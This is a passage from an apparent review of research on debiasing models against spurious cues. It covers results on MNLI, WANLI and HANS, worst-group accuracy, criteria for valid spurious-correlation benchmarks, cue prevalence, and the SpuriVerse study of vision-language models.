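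Rajaee and colleagues report a much larger gain. They tested their MNLI models on WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers then filtered and corrected. Longer training and forgettable examples added 0.6 to 2.3 points. The product of experts raised BERT's score from 56.9% to 71.6% and RoBERTa's from 59.7% to 73.4%.

If this result holds, it is the largest transfer gain in this literature, but it is large enough to need checking. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, a RoBERTa-large trained on WANLI scored 76.2% on held-out WANLI data. A smaller model that had never seen WANLI would have come within three points of that score. The scores may not all be based on the same number of labels, because Rajaee and colleagues merge neutral and contradiction in their experiments, and scores on two labels are higher than scores on three.

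### Training data without counterexamples

Most debiasing methods give more weight to training examples where the cue misleads. *Fighting Bias with Bias* examines what happens when the training data contain hardly any such examples. The researchers split existing datasets into biased and anti-biased examples, then trained models on the biased ones and tested them on the anti-biased ones.

They made this division in three ways. For the first two, they took the examples that were hardest for a RoBERTa-base model to learn, one using the full input and the other only part of it. For the third, they grouped examples by the model's internal representations and looked at the labels within each group. If most examples in a group were labeled as entailed, the others counted as anti-biased.

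This grouping method kept 79% of the MNLI training data. RoBERTa-large trained on it got 50.5% of the anti-biased test pairs right, compared with 71.9% after training on all the data. Training on a random 79% also gave 71.9%, so the missing counterexamples caused the drop, not the smaller size. Removing them lowered accuracy on the original MNLI test data by only about two points, but accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

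The researchers then tried two methods of reducing bias on the biased training sets. They used the example-weighting version of self-debiasing, Utama and colleagues' method for unknown biases. Separately, they trained only on the one-third of examples for which the model's confidence varied most during training.

| Training | MNLI, anti-biased test pairs | QQP, anti-biased test pairs |
|---|---|---|
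| Biased examples only | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| The same, with self-debiasing | 50.7 | 33.1 |
| The same, with filtering | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| All training examples | 71.9 | 73.5 |

The remedies raised scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points, less than 5% of the gap left by the missing examples. Returning a fifth of those examples to the training set closed about half of the gap. For MNLI, that fifth is only about 4% of the original training data.

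The failure makes sense, because a method cannot emphasise counterexamples that the training set lacks. Most real datasets contain a few, so this setting is harsher than usual, and the researchers tested only two remedies. The experiment still shows that a gain measured on a model trained on MNLI depends on the counterexamples in MNLI, and the same method may gain nothing on a dataset where the cue has fewer exceptions.

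### Worst-group accuracy

Image researchers usually measure debiasing by worst-group accuracy. The worst group, such as birds against an unusual background in Waterbirds, serves the same purpose as a hard subset for text.

Worst-group accuracy is less likely than accuracy on a hard subset to improve when debiasing merely makes a model invert a cue. Suppose a model gets 98% of the cue-aligned images right and 60% of the cue-opposed ones. If debiasing made it invert the cue, the two figures could swap. Accuracy on a hard subset of cue-opposed images would then rise by 38 points, while worst-group accuracy would stay at 60%. Worst-group accuracy requires a cue label for every test image, however, and covers only labelled cues.

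Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined whether benchmarks that use worst-group accuracy agree on which methods are best. Using published results for 22 methods, they computed the correlation, for each pair of benchmarks, between the methods' worst-group accuracies on one and those on the other.

Methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most popular benchmarks, were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of images of objects in different contexts, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores on these two benchmarks varied about equally between methods, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement is not due to one benchmark having become too easy.

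Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may be noise. On Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting was the best method in the published results, but LISA was the best in the researchers' own runs. If the best method can change between runs of the same benchmark, two benchmarks could have different winners even if they measured the same thing. But noise alone would not easily produce a negative correlation over 22 methods.

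### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions that a benchmark should meet before anyone trusts its ranking:

- Ordinary training must fail on it, so that some groups do much worse than others.
- It must tell methods apart, so that their worst-group accuracies differ.
- It must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

The last condition requires a measure of similarity. The researchers use the extent to which the cue makes the task harder for a given model:

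K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model)]

The reweighted model is the same network, trained so that every group counts equally. If K is high, removing the cue's advantage helps the worst group a lot. If K is near zero, the cue is not what makes the task difficult. Unlike a correlation between cue and label, K also depends on how easily the model can learn the cue. On altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the researchers strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they obscured the cue by adding noise to the background.

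For each benchmark, the researchers measured how fast its agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows. The last column of the table gives this slope (higher is better). They built Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. They also built Animals vs. Plants, whose supposed cue, the region where a photo was taken, is almost impossible for a model to detect.

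| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, ordinary training | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST (digits) | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
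| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three conditions. Its groups are almost equally easy for an ordinary model, so debiasing methods have nothing to fix. Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI meet the first two conditions but not the third. This is the intended result for Animals vs. Plants, and it suggests that the criteria work. Borderline cases are harder to judge because the paper sets no fixed thresholds. MetaShift, for example, passes even though it separates methods no better than Animals vs. Plants does.

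The result for MultiNLI matters most for text debiasing, but it is the least secure. K depends on the model, and the researchers say that values from ResNet, their image network, cannot be compared with values from BERT. Yet all the benchmarks they compared with MultiNLI, except CivilComments, consist of images, so its low agreement could reflect the difference between text and images. The low K is more informative because it suggests that the labelled cue, usually a negation in the hypothesis, is not the main difficulty for BERT in the worst group. None of this applies directly to HANS or the hard subsets, which test other groups of examples.

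### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues found four methods that did well on most benchmarks. GroupDRO trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, two others balance the groups by weighting or resampling, and the fourth retrains the classifier on balanced data. For a new dataset, they advise computing its K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K.

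To test this advice, they treated each dataset in turn as new and also included Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from around the world. The table gives the worst-group accuracy a user would get from each way of choosing.

| New dataset | Best average, all benchmarks (GroupDRO) | Best average, valid benchmarks (resampling) | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
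| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |

Choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++. Most of its advantages were below one point, though, and on MetaShift it scored 7.7 points lower than resampling. On average, resampling reached 72.3%, choosing by the closest benchmark 71.8% and GroupDRO 71.5%. Leaving out invalid benchmarks therefore seems to help at least as much as looking for the most similar one. Waterbirds is also an easy test of the advice to use the closest benchmark, because its closest benchmark is the copy that the researchers made of it.

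Computing K requires cue labels for the new dataset. Someone with those labels could hold out part of the data and compare a few methods on it directly, which would be more reliable than any benchmark. The advice mainly saves computation, since K takes only two training runs.

### Weaker and rarer cues

Even consistent results across benchmarks could mislead if the benchmarks' cues differ from those in real data. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with two measures. The magnitude of a cue is how much its presence changes the distribution of labels. Prevalence is the share of examples that contain any cue whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

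In typical benchmarks, every example contains a strong cue. Each Waterbirds image has either land or water in the background, and both predict the label. At a low threshold, prevalence in such benchmarks is 1. Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web images, and 0.15 for the link between race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending.

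They also explain why low prevalence should be common. Suppose 5% of claims contain "did not", and 83% of those claims are refuted, compared with 20% of all claims. Then 17% of claims without the phrase are refuted, which is almost the overall rate. The phrase is therefore a strong cue when present, but its absence gives a model almost no information about the label. Presence and absence can both be strong cues only if the feature occurs in roughly half of the examples and the labels are similarly balanced.

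Two datasets are a small sample, and each figure covers only one pair of attributes, but MNLI fits the pattern. Only about 2,400 of its 392,702 training examples (0.6%) fall under the lexical overlap rule that HANS tests.

To see whether prevalence matters, Kuang and colleagues built versions of two image datasets with weaker or rarer cues. They tested methods that find cues without labels, such as Learning from Failure (LfF). It trains an auxiliary model that is supposed to learn the cue, then weights each example by

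weight = auxiliary loss / (auxiliary loss + main loss)

The table gives accuracy on images where the cue misleads. The modified LfF is the researchers' own improvement.

| Cue in the training data | Coloured MNIST: ordinary | LfF | Modified LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary | LfF | Modified LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 48.5 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 37.1 |
| Strong and rare | 85.2 | 58.0 | 90.6 | 55.9 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
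| Weak and rare | 91.1 | 68.4 | 91.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 62.0 |

LfF helped when the cue was strong and common, as in the usual benchmarks. When the cue was rare, LfF did much worse than ordinary training, even on the images it was meant to help with. Most examples then lack the cue, so the auxiliary model learns the task itself from them. Its loss on those examples falls, so the formula gives them little weight, although they are the most useful.

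The modification removes the information needed for the task from the auxiliary model's input, for example by cutting each image into patches and shuffling them, so that the model can still use colour but not shape. This removed nearly all of the damage. With rare cues, though, the modified method beat ordinary training in only one of four cases, so its main benefit was to prevent the harm that debiasing can do.

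Results on less artificial data were mixed. Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with more weight on the first one's errors, raised worst-group accuracy from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments and from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI. GroupDRO, which uses cue labels, did better than ordinary training on all three datasets. A method's gains can therefore carry over to other datasets, and having cue labels seems to make this more likely.

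### Unseen cues in vision-language models

All these experiments train a model for one task. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied general vision-language models, for which nobody has a list of cues in the training data. They started from 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o and human annotators to pick out errors that a misleading feature might explain. For instance, an umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining when the sun is visibly shining.

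For each candidate cue, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the cues where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues, each with one original image and ten generated ones. The original images form a kind of hard subset because they all come from GPT-4o's errors. None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, beat the 40.7% expected from guessing on these original images.

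Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the cues and tested it on original images with others. Accuracy on the unseen cues rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on original images, and to 78.4% after training on the more numerous generated ones. The unseen cues, a fifth of the total, cover only about 25 test images, so the uncertainty is large, but the 43-point gain far exceeds it. This is the clearest case in which training against some cues helped with others. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to ignore distracting features and look at the whole scene.

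However, the same training lowered the model's overall performance by 14%, which the researchers take as a sign that models also rely on such shortcuts for ordinary questions. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to reject the most tempting answer, since the answer a cue suggests is wrong in every fine-tuning example built around one. That strategy would work for any cue in the collection but fail on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned model on images that show both the umbrella and rain would help to distinguish the two explanations.

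Prompting helped less but also did less harm to accuracy on ordinary questions. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for misleading features and not to rely on them, its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original images and fell from 80.5% to 78.6% on ordinary questions.
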